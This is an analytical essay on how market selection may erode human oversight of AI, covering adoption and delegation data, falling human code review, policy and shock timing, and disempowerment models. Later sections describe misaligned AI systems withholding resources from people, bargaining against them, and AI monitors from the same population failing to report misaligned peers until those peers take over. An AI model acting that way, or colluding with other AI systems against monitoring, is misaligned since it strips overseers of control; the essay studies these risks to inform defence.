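Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms which fail to maximise profit lose resources to firms that do, so economists may treat the survivors as if they had calculated correctly. The same argument implies that investors with mistaken beliefs lose their money to better-informed ones. Alvaro Sandroni later proved a version of this for complete markets, where people can bet on every possible outcome. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) found that selection favours profit-maximising firms, but that the market's long-run behaviour can still differ from that of a model containing only such firms.

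Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) examines how long markets take to eliminate investors who are wrong about the economy's average growth rate. If all investors in the model have the same preferences, the mistaken ones cannot survive in the long run, but Yan found that selection was "excessively slow" when the model used realistic numbers.

Suppose that growth typically varies by 3 percentage points from year to year, and one group of investors overestimates average growth by half a point. With logarithmic preferences, the group's wealth relative to everyone else's shrinks on average by (0.5/3)²/2, or about 1.4% a year. Its share of wealth takes around 316 years to fall from 90% to 10%, and luck affects its wealth more than the mistake does for roughly the first 140 years. Halving the error would make this fall take four times as long, because the formula squares the error.

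Yan also shows that even a slight difference in preferences can change the long-run outcome and let a mistaken investor dominate the market. In the example, the mistaken group would eventually own almost everything if it spent 1.5 percentage points less of its wealth each year than its rivals did. Similarly, a firm that pays for unprofitable human checks could outgrow its competitors by reinvesting more of its earnings.

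### Productive firms don't always win

Economists can test for selection among firms by checking whether the more productive ones grow faster. Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues tested this for Italy and France in *Corporate Performances and Market Selection* (2010). They found large, lasting differences in productivity within industries but only a weak link between productivity and growth. In 2015 Dosi and other colleagues got a similar result for France, Germany, Britain and the United States. A firm's growth depended more on whether its productivity had recently improved than on whether it was more productive than its rivals, and most of the variation in growth had other causes.

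Such weak selection can let large productivity differences persist. Chad Syverson calculated in 2004 that in a typical, narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity ranking produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom.

Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson offered part of the explanation in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008). They studied plants that make nearly uniform products, such as concrete and cardboard boxes, so they could separate technical efficiency from prices and demand. Demand affected a plant's survival more than efficiency did. A bank with loyal customers might likewise keep its human loan officers long after they stopped being the cheapest option.

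Selection was much stronger in American retail. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan reported in 2006 that almost all the growth in retail labour productivity during the 1990s came from new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed. If AI changes a business as thoroughly as the big chains changed retail, the main threat to human oversight may come from new firms that start without it, and researchers who study only established firms would miss it.

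### Motors, horses and cameras

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies invented over the past two centuries. The average lag between invention and adoption was 45 years, and it was shorter for newer technologies. These lags measure the wait before a technology starts to spread within a country, which is closer to the time it takes for somebody to try a new practice. They therefore can't be converted to a selection strength.

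Factory electrification does allow an estimate of s. According to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and half of it only around 1920, which gives s ≈ 0.15. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big savings came from putting a motor on each machine and arranging the machines in the order of the work, but this often required a new building when the old one was still usable.

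Americans replaced horses much faster on roads than on farms. On roads, cars went from 10% to 90% of the combined number of cars and horses in about 12 years, according to Nebojša Nakićenović's *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (1986), which implies s ≈ 0.37. On farms, the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million around 1918 to about 3 million in 1960, an average decline of 5% a year. Since farms needed at least as much pulling power in 1960 as in 1918, s must have averaged at least 0.05.

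Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri argue in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014) that it made sense for farmers to delay adopting tractors, because early models were poor and farm labour was cheap. Habit was probably not the main reason for the delay. When people wait for reasons like these, they can switch quickly once costs change.

Maja Svanberg and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AI in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), comparing the cost of building a computer vision system with the wages it would save. In one example, five bakers who earn $48,000 each spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system could save the bakery about $14,000 a year, too little to pay for it. Across the American economy, firms would have found it worthwhile to automate visual tasks accounting for only 23% of the wages they paid for such work. Even if costs fell by 20% a year, automating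 most of the rest would take decades.

The estimate assumed that each firm would pay to adapt a system to its own task. Firms can now subscribe to general models that interpret images as well as text, and suppliers spread development costs over millions of customers. Svanberg and colleagues had said that selling AI as a service would speed up adoption. The 23% figure is therefore too low for 2026, although the bakery would still have to pay for cameras and for connecting them to its equipment.

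### Paying for AI and using it

Figures on AI adoption can refer to very different things. A firm has access to AI when it pays for a tool, and uses AI when its staff do some of their work with it. It delegates to AI when the AI carries out a task that a person would otherwise have done. Loss of control would mean people could no longer stop or redirect AI systems. A firm can delegate a great deal without losing control, as when it hires a contractor it can dismiss.

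In a large sample of businesses from Ramp, a company that handles business payments, the share with access to AI passed 50% by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) gives the exact figure as 55.9% and points out that a business counts if it made a single payment during the month.

The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, and gets much lower figures. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question from use in producing goods and services to use in any business function. With the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in late September 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use,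 every two weeks*.

The levels of the two series aren't comparable, but the log odds rise by about 0.5 a year in both. If that continued, 90% of American firms would use AI by about 2033. Firms expected slower growth. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

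The share of firms that use AI understates the share of workers those firms employ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Workers also adopt AI without waiting for their employers. In a November 2025 survey, about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work (cited in Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

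Most of this use was still shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the Census data that Tabarrok discusses, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. Someone who read only the adoption rates would overestimate how much work people had handed over to AI by then.

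### Handing over the work

Delegation has gone furthest in the companies that build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If the starting share was 3%, its log odds rose by about 4 a year.

OpenAI's staff switched even faster from chatbots, which answer one request at a time, to Codex, an agent that works through a task on its own. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the average employee's share of AI output that came from Codex rose from under 10% in August 2025 to over 85% in June 2026, which implies a slope of at least 4.7. Engineers adopted it first, and the average engineer had moved most of their usage by December. Lawyers and recruiters reached the same point around April, but they switched much faster once they started. The Codex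 share measures which AI tool people chose, so it doesn't show what fraction of all their work they delegated.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. People still intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they set the research priorities. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks that summer after a security incident, so managers could still stop part of the process while agents were doing a large share of the work.

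Control of this kind can weaken before anyone tests it. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work that models drive (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). A manager who no longer understands a project may not know when to stop it, even if they have the power to do so.

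### Who still checks?

Programmers leave unusually good records of oversight because a proposed change to a program, called a pull request, normally needs someone's approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their output within a year, and their output reached roughly double in the tenth month. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

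The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer, a better sign that somebody had read the code closely, fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. If human review fell mostly after early 2025, s was about 1.2 for any human review and 0.8 for human review with comments. If the fall was spread over the whole study period, both values are about half that.

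These are among the few direct measurements of how strongly selection acts against human oversight. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell mainly because the amount of code grew while human attention stayed nearly fixed. Neither faster growth by rival firms nor imitation caused the decline. The company's pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, and the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The reviewed share might level off if the amount of code stopped growing.

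The company had little immediate reason to reverse course, since the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. He and colleagues caution that this measure can miss defects that appear slowly. They also consider the company an unusually favourable setting for AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on the tools.

Open-source AI projects followed a different pattern, in which people kept reviewing code but commented on it less. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects from 224 organisations and found that people still reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, the same as in early 2024. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, but this gap vanished when contributors were weighted equally. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 46% as many comments per line as in early 2024 on code without detectable AI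 use, and 36% as many on AI-assisted code. Counting only whether a review took place would put s near zero for most of these projects and miss the decline in attention.

People also supervise AI agents while the agents work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. In June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, a slope of about 2.1 a year.

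A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention, because most commands are harmless. When Claude presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. They may be moving their oversight from single steps to overall aims, which would preserve much of their influence as long as the agent follows the plan. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users do so more often. The overall share of such sessions can therefore rise simply because users gain experience.

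### Deferring to AI in private life

Outside the workplace, the best evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which Duvenaud co-authored. The paper analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that Claude might distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. One example is a user who asks for the exact wording of messages to a partner and appears to send them unchanged. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

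Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in over 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common, particularly from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The increase also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain it. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of raters may have changed. The study also measures potential rather than actual harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what the person did afterwards. Neither these data nor any others yet support an estimate of the selection strength for loss of control.

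### The measured speeds side by side

The table lists these selection strengths. Most rows are based on only two dates, which isn't enough to tell whether the log odds followed a straight line.

| Change | Selection strength per year | Years to go from 10% to 90%, or back |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories, 1899–1920 | 0.15 | 29 |
| Cars replacing horses on US roads | 0.37 | 12 |
| US firms using AI, 2025–2026 | 0.5 | 9 |
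| Decline of commented human review at one software company | 0.4–0.8 | 6–11 |
| Decline of any human review at the same company | 0.6–1.2 | 4–7 |
| Claude Code users with standing permissions, mid-2026 | 2.1 | 2 |
| AI-written code at Anthropic, 2025–2026 | about 4 | 1 |
| OpenAI staff moving from chatbots to agents, 2025–2026 | at least 4.7 | under 1 |

AI use is spreading through American firms a little faster than cars replaced horses on the road. Delegation to AI inside the leading AI companies has been about ten times faster. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review declined more slowly than AI authorship grew, so people kept checking much of the work for some time after they had stopped writing it.

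The fastest rows come from companies that make the tools, employ many programmers and don't pay retail prices for AI. A hospital or a tax office may never change at that speed. But the slow rows for firms are counts of any use at all, so they don't show how quickly a hospital would delegate work once it had a system it trusted.

### Why the past may mislead

Historical cases may lead us to underestimate the speed of the transition, because a software supplier can change its product for every customer at once, while electric motors often required new buildings. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, so that an automated check replaces most requests for human approval. Users could switch back, and Anthropic still advised them to review high-stakes changes themselves, but this one decision changed the usual form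 of oversight for a very large number of people.

People also copy a new practice faster when it is easy to see and try. The lawyers and recruiters at OpenAI had colleagues who already used the agent, and they didn't need to learn programming first. Anthropic reports that across GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the share of projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026.

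Other evidence suggests the newest figures could overstate the speed of the transition. The order to double output had little effect of its own at the company He and colleagues studied. Developers produced about 12% more when they first adopted AI, and most of the gain came over the following months as they used it more. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Banks, hospitals and governments have a lot of old software, which may hold back AI much as old factory buildings held back electric motors.

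Law and liability add further delays. When Anthropic changed the default for individuals and teams, it temporarily left large organisations on the old setting so that their administrators could review the change. Bodkin and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. But when American bank regulators revised their guidance on the use of models in 2026, they excluded generative AI and AI agents.

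Where the law requires a human check, the share of decisions that a person formally approves can stay near 100% for decades. But the attention people give each approval could halve within about two years, judging by the comments per line in open-source projects.

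## Can shocks or policy stop the process before it converges?

Whether a new law, a war or a financial crisis interrupts a decline in oversight depends on which is shorter, the convergence time T or the wait for such an event.

Suppose that interventions arrive at random, with the same chance λ each year (the intervention rate). The probability that none arrives within T years is then

e^(−λT)

With λ = 0.03, an intervention comes every 33 years on average. If the overseen share takes 88 years to fall from 90% to 10%, as it does when the selection strength s is 0.05, the chance of no intervention during that time is about 7%. If the fall takes 22 years, the chance is 52%, and if it takes 4.4 years, it is 88%.

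Since T is 4.39/s for this fall, the chance of at least one intervention before the share reaches 10% depends only on the ratio of the intervention rate λ to s. For an even chance, λ has to be about 16% of s, which is one intervention every 127 years on average when s = 0.05 and one every six years when s = 1.

An intervention can also arrive before the process converges but after most of the overseen share is gone. With λ = 0.03, half of first interventions come within 23 years. By year 23, the overseen share has fallen from 90% to 74% if s = 0.05, to 8% if s = 0.2, and to less than one part in a billion if s = 1.

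Nobody has measured λ, and using a single best guess makes a slow process look safer than it is. If λ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.05, the average is still 0.03, but the chance of no intervention in 88 years is 21%, compared with 7% if λ is known to be 0.03. Nearly all of that 21% comes from the possibility that λ is 0.01. The rate could also rise over time as the damage becomes visible, or fall as people lose the influence they need to intervene.

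### Slowing, reversing and delaying

A policy that lowers s but keeps it above zero only slows the process. Suppose a subsidy for review software halves s from 0.05 to 0.025 after 44 years, when the overseen share has fallen to 50%. The fall from 50% to 10% then takes 88 years instead of 44, and the equilibrium share is still zero.

Sahoo discounts remedies that only postpone the endpoint, but the extra 44 years also allow time for further interventions. With λ = 0.03, the chance of at least one in that period is 73%.

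A rule that makes oversight profitable changes the equilibrium. A fine on unchecked loans might let overseen lending grow 0.02 a year faster than unoverseen lending. Full oversight is then the stable state, but this difference in growth alone would take 220 years to raise the overseen share of lending from 10% back to 90%. A law that requires the check can work much faster, since every bank has to comply on the same day.

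A temporary rule delays. If it changes the selection strength from s to s′ for D years and then lapses, every later milestone moves back by

D(1 − s′/s) years

A ten-year freeze on the shares (s′ = 0) delays the process by ten years. A rule that turns overseen lending's disadvantage of 0.05 into an advantage of 0.05 for ten years delays it by twenty. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) finds the same pattern in a growth model, where temporary policies change the path but not long-run growth, and the timing of a permanent policy affects only the transition.

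Lo and Zhao prove that human control over AI replication can't change which behaviour selection favours after that control ends. The timing of action matters more when people have to reverse earlier losses. If they start rewarding helpful AI systems late, those systems must first regain the share they lost. In the lending example, each year of decline at a rate of 0.05 takes two and a half years to reverse at 0.02.

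The effects of temporary measures usually wear off, but there are exceptions. In Lo and Zhao's model, if control has eliminated the fully self-directed lineages, the population can afterwards fall only to the least aligned type still present, unless new variants appear. This would be weak protection for human oversight, because any bank can quickly reintroduce unchecked lending.

Temporary measures can also have permanent effects when a system has two stable states. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) models how large a penalty courts will enforce where human oversight of AI has to remain effective. Either a permissive or a restrictive doctrine can sustain itself, because people draft contracts according to what they expect courts to accept. A sufficiently severe and long capital constraint moves the law from one doctrine to the other, where it stays after the constraint ends. When both doctrines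 are possible, an authoritative statement, such as guidance from an appeal court, can establish the permissive one at no fiscal cost.

In the same model, the very-long-run prediction differs greatly from what would happen in a working lifetime. As the sharing of AI models increases, the prediction turns against the permissive doctrine when one parameter passes 2.50. But if noise is low enough to make a collapse irreversible, a permissive doctrine at that point survives for thousands of periods. Its loss within thirty periods becomes likely only once the parameter reaches a value between 2.83 and 3.01, close to the 3.05 at which the doctrine stops being an equilibrium. A reformer who relied on the very-long-run prediction would give up on the doctrine far too early.

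*To regulate or not* (2019) models developers racing for AI supremacy and finds that the right policy depends on how soon one of them could win. In a long race, but not a short one, society does better under some conditions if developers take more risks, so a rule that enforced caution would then do harm.

### How often shocks must come

One intervention is rarely enough if selection goes on afterwards. Suppose that scandals occasionally prompt firms to restore human checks, and that each scandal raises the log odds of oversight by Δ. Between scandals the log odds fall by s a year. The average yearly change is λΔ − s, so the shocks hold selection off only if

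λΔ ≥ s

A shock that quadruples the odds has Δ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. At s = 0.05, such a shock has to occur about every 28 years to offset the decline. For the decline of human review at the software company that He and colleagues studied, s ranges from 0.4 to 1.2, so the shock has to occur every three and a half years at the lowest value and every 14 months at the highest. Quadrupling the odds also raises the share much less when oversight is rare. It lifts a share of 50% to 80%, but a share of 1% only to 3.9%.

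Even when the condition holds exactly, the overseen share can fall sharply by chance. If a shock quadruples the odds once every 28 years on average, about one century in eight has at most one shock, and a share that started such a century at 50% would end it below 3%. Smaller, more frequent shocks are more dependable. If each shock raises the odds by only 10% but one comes about every two years, the average effect is the same, and a share that starts at 50% typically ends the century between 33% and 67%, compared with 7% to 93% under the rare, large shocks.

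Some shocks don't need any surviving oversight to build on. A regulator might order banks to restore checks on half of all unchecked loans, however few checked ones remain. Schlomann (2017), in *Stationary moments, diffusion limits, and extinction times for logistic growth*, analysed populations that grow towards a ceiling and lose a fixed fraction of their members in random catastrophes. Unoverseen lending grows in just this way in the two-type equation, with a ceiling of 100%. If each order leaves a fraction f of it unoverseen, Schlomann's formula implies that the overseen share averages

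λ|ln f| / s

in the long run, up to a limit of 100%. With s = 0.05 and an order covering half of unchecked lending every 50 years on average, this is 28%. As with a steady yearly return of checks, some oversight always survives, but here it can become scarce for long periods. The share jumps above 50% after each order and then takes at least 44 years to fall to 10%. The limit of 100% is reached when λ|ln f| equals s, which is the earlier condition again with |ln f| in place of Δ.

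Shocks can also speed up delegation. An army whose enemy jams its radio links has a reason to let drones choose targets without an operator, and a bank that is short of money may dismiss its reviewers. If half of shocks quadruple the odds of oversight and the rest halve them, the average Δ drops from 1.39 to 0.35. At s = 0.05, a shock then has to come every seven years instead of every 28.

Governments that worry about security may encourage checks on AI while resisting limits on their own use of it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes two American measures. On 2 June 2026, an executive order asked AI companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing before release. Three days later, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

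Severe crises especially threaten a practice that is already rare. Schlomann compared random catastrophes with continuous fluctuations that leave the average population the same, and found that catastrophes drive the population extinct sooner, often by orders of magnitude. By analogy, the last few firms with human checks might survive decades of ordinary market swings and then disappear in a single severe crisis.

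### Rules that come and go

Governments often repeal what their predecessors adopted. Suppose the selection strength is s₁ for τ₁ years without a rule and s₂ for τ₂ years with it, and that this cycle repeats. The log odds fall by s₁τ₁ + s₂τ₂ in each cycle, so over many cycles the effective selection strength is the time average

s̄ = (s₁τ₁ + s₂τ₂) / (τ₁ + τ₂)

If s is 0.05 without the rule and −0.03 with it, the rule has to be in force at least five eighths of the time to stop the decline. If it is in force for eight years out of every sixteen, the average, s̄, is 0.01, and the fall from 90% to 10% takes roughly 440 years instead of 88.

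McEnany and Good (2026), in *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments*, give the same average for a mutation whose effect depends on its surroundings. But this average determines the outcome only if conditions change faster than selection acts. If conditions change more slowly than a mutation takes over, the outcome depends on current conditions. The same limit applies to oversight. At s = 1.2, four years without the rule reduce the overseen share from 90% to 7%, even if the long-run average is favourable.

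Between these two cases, the variant with the best average may not win. McEnany and Good simulated large populations in which many mutations compete at once. A mutation that did well in one environment and badly in the other could be 10 to 100 times as likely to take over as one with the same average and no such trade-off. While conditions favor the mutation, its carriers multiply and pick up other useful mutations, which they keep when conditions worsen. Firms might gain from a repeal in a similar way. A bank that dropped its checks during a four-year repeal could use that time to automate the rest of its business, and it would keep that advantage after the rule returned.

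Chance also affects which competitor wins in small populations. *Effective fitness under fluctuating selection with genetic drift* reports a simulation with an effective population of 1,000, in which a mutant had a 1% advantage at some times and a 10% disadvantage at others. Its average fitness was 0.6% below its rival's, but it still took over. An industry with a few dozen firms could be just as unpredictable.

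To find s̄, an analyst has to measure the selection strength under each regime and average those measurements, because the average strictness of the law isn't enough. In the experiment behind *Predicting population genetic change in an autocorrelated random environment*, biologists tracked the log odds of two competing strains at different salt levels. One strain's advantage was smaller when the salt level fluctuated than when it stayed constant at the same mean. Similarly, a strict rule that applies half the time may have a different effect from a half-strict rule that always applies.

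### How fast governments act

The US government showed in 2026 that it can intervene within hours. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before sharing its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models with any foreign national, including its own employees. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It suspended both models for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was open to the public again on 1 July.

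This temporary rule caused a delay of less than three weeks, and Chatham House argues that restricting models just before release doesn't slow frontier development. The order also concerned foreign access and didn't address human oversight, so it shows only how quickly a government can act. Rules made this way can also be hard to rely on. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the administration's new approach as a de facto licensing system for AI models, but the administration still hadn't published the framework, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

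Congress works more slowly. By 23 July, the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of the most advanced AI, had gone from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises that speed. But Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September and none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act had been revised by early December but was still only a proposal.

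Another proposal, the draft SAFE AI Act, comes closest to acting on s directly. It would let a federal agency require AI companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast capabilities grow. A company that kept its checks would then no longer lose ground to competitors that dropped them, at least among the firms the law covers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the timetable the act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

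International rules take even longer. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years, according to *The Science Diplomat*, before agreeing in Geneva in November 2026 to start drawing up rules. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that countries now have two years to make proposals, which could be binding or optional.

The table shows how far the overseen share would fall from 90% during delays of these lengths. The two higher selection strengths again come from the software company.

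| Delay before a rule takes effect | s = 0.05 | s = 0.4 | s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes (the June export order) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 18 months (most of the draft SAFE AI Act) | 89% | 83% | 60% |
| 15 years (13 years of weapons talks and two of drafting) | 81% | 2% | about 1 in 7 million |

At s = 0.05, most oversight remains even after the slowest of these procedures. At s = 1.2, an 18-month wait takes up two fifths of the time the share takes to fall to 10%. These delays exclude the time a legislature needs to notice the problem and pass the law, which is still unknown for the SAFE AI Act.

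### Thirty-one years to the first factory inspectors

Parliaments have overcome this kind of competitive pressure before. In early nineteenth-century Britain, a cotton mill that shortened its working day had higher costs than rival mills, so even owners who disliked long hours for children had a reason to keep the hours long. Some owners therefore wanted a law that would bind their competitors too.

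Parliament passed its first factory law in 1802, to protect apprentices, and another in 1819 that banned children under nine from cotton mills. Mill owners widely ignored both laws, which relied on local magistrates and unpaid visitors for enforcement. The Factory Act of 1833 was the first to appoint professional inspectors. It also extended the ban on children under nine to most textile mills and limited children under 13 to 48 hours a week. In 1847 Parliament set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills. Owners evaded the limit by working people in relays, which made hours nearly impossible to check until a new Act in 1850 fixed the times at which women and teenagers could work. That Act also made their day slightly longer. The laws did not cover most other factories until 1867.

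The law changed mill owners' incentives. An owner who kept a ten-year-old at work for twelve hours risked a fine, and an owner who didn't was no longer at a disadvantage against rivals who obeyed the law. But four inspectors had to cover thousands of mills, and fines were small. Historians also disagree about how much the Acts contributed to the decline in child labour. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that rising incomes and new machinery were already reducing it. On that view, s was already changing sign, and the law sped up the change.

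The problem could still be fixed after the 31 years between the first law and the first inspectors, because the mills were still there and an inspector could shorten the working day by enforcing limits on hours. A delay of that length would reduce the share of decisions under human oversight from 90% to 66% at s = 0.05. At s = 0.4, only four decisions in 100,000 would still be under human oversight, and a regulator would by then need to find people who still knew how to check the rest.

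## Can humans lose the power to intervene before the process converges?

People can lose the ability to reverse a process long before it reaches equilibrium. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they have no realistic way to regain it. Delegating decisions doesn't by itself meet the second condition, because people may still be able to take them back. The "effectively irreversible" loss of influence in *Position* happens once the second condition holds, when people may still oversee a large share of decisions.

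### An intervention rate that falls

If the chance of an intervention is the same every year, one is certain to come eventually. Suppose instead that the intervention rate is λ₀x, so that it falls in proportion to the overseen share x. While x falls by a small amount dx, dx/(s·x(1 − x)) years pass. The expected number of interventions in that time is λ₀·dx/(s(1 − x)), because x cancels. Adding this up from the starting share x₀ down to zero gives a finite total, so the chance that no intervention ever comes is

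(1 − x₀)^(λ₀/s)

The table uses x₀ = 0.9 and λ₀ = 0.03. Its last two columns show when the chance of any further intervention drops to 10%, which is one way to define a point of no return.

| Selection strength s (per year) | Chance that no intervention ever comes | Overseen share when the remaining chance is 10% | Years until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 3% | 553 |
| 0.05 | 25% | 16% | 77 |
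| 0.2 | 71% | 50% | 11 |
| 1 | 93% | already below 10% at the start | 0 |

At s = 0.2, people still oversee half of all activity when they pass this point. A slow process gives them more time to intervene, but the extra time helps only while they still have influence. At s = 0.05, 70% of the expected interventions come in the first 44 years, while the share of activity people oversee falls from 90% to 50%.

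These figures are only illustrative, because λ₀ is a guess and influence may not fall in proportion to oversight. If the rate fell with the square of x, the 25% would become 43%. If people kept a small chance of intervening however little they oversaw, an intervention would again be certain eventually.

### Leverage over an AI that needs people less

Mohseni asks when an AI that doesn't care about people would still leave them as well off as they were before AI. People have two kinds of leverage: the AI may need their work and institutions, and they may be able to harm it if bargaining fails, for example by cutting off its electricity. Let θ be the fraction of its potential output that the AI could produce without human cooperation, γ the fraction it would lose in a conflict, and n the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as before. The AI will accept a deal that leaves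 them better off than that only if

n < (1 − θ) + γ

Suppose people need a third of all resources and could do damage equal to a tenth of the AI's output. If the AI can produce half its output without them, their leverage is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is enough. If it can produce 80% without them, their leverage is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is too little. Leverage from the threat of damage also shrinks as the AI grows, unless the damage people can do grows as fast. Damage worth 50 units is half the output of an AI that can produce 100 units, but a twentieth of the output of one that can produce 1,000.

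Enough leverage makes a good deal possible for people but doesn't guarantee it, because an AI that bargains hard may pay them only what it must to keep them working. Mohseni tried 16,384 parameter combinations with γ set to zero. A good deal was possible in 62% of them, but people got one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose.

Mohseni's model tracks capability rather than time, so how soon people lose out depends on how fast capability grows. On the paper's illustrative path, capability grows a thousandfold. Once it has grown about 6.5-fold, an AI that doesn't care about people leaves them worse off than before. At that point, the AI could still produce only a third of its output without them. After about 78-fold growth, people can no longer get a good deal. These points would come after 2.7 and 6.3 years if capability doubled every year, or after 13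 and 31 years if it doubled every five.

People could try to secure good terms in advance. In Mohseni's two-period model, people and the AI strike a first bargain. People can then halt further development and keep those terms, or continue and bargain again with a more capable AI that needs them less. They halt if they expect the second bargain to be worse for them, even when continuing could have benefited both sides. A binding promise about the second bargain would prevent these wasteful halts. But people have to bargain for that promise too, and it has to bind a party that may later outwit its enforcers, so people should secure it while they can still halt.

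In a numerical example, wasteful halts occur in 65% of the second-period conditions when the AI doesn't care about people and in 86% when it cares moderately. The share rises because a moderately caring AI offers better terms in the first period and people have more to lose by continuing. Wasteful halts disappear only when the AI's care is nearly perfect. In the model, people can halt only once, so the point of no return is the end of the first period.

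### When the monitors change too

Mohseni also finds a tipping point within the AI population. Suppose aligned systems leave 20% of their resources to people and misaligned ones keep everything. Monitors detect misaligned systems 80% of the time and take half the resources of those they detect. The expected penalty is 40% of a misaligned system's resources, more than the 20% it gains by leaving people nothing, so misaligned systems die out.

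The outcome changes if the monitors are AI systems from the same population. As misaligned systems spread, fewer monitors do their job. Misaligned systems take over once their share exceeds

1 − g/(rq)

where g is the share that aligned systems leave to people, r is the fraction of resources that a detected system loses, and q is the chance of detection when every monitor is aligned. Here the tipping point is 50%. If aligned systems left people 30% instead of 20%, it would drop to 25%, because generosity costs aligned systems more.

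Just past the tipping point, the danger is hard to see because the misaligned share takes longer to grow from 51% to 60% than from 60% to 90%. At 51%, taking 52% of a detected system's resources instead of 50% would reverse the spread, but above 75%, even taking everything would not. People could still recover by bringing in monitors from outside the population, whose detection rate would stay at 80%. Mohseni recommends using such monitors from the start.

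### Skills that nobody practises

People can restrain AI only if they keep skills that work without it. In Appendix C of their coevolution paper, Lo and Zhao model how natural selection could erode these skills. People either maintain independent skills, which lowers their reproduction by 30% in the example, or rely on AI. Occasionally AI fails so badly that only independent people have children. The share of independent people that selection favours equals the probability of such a failure per human generation divided by the proportional reduction in reproduction from staying independent, up to 100%.

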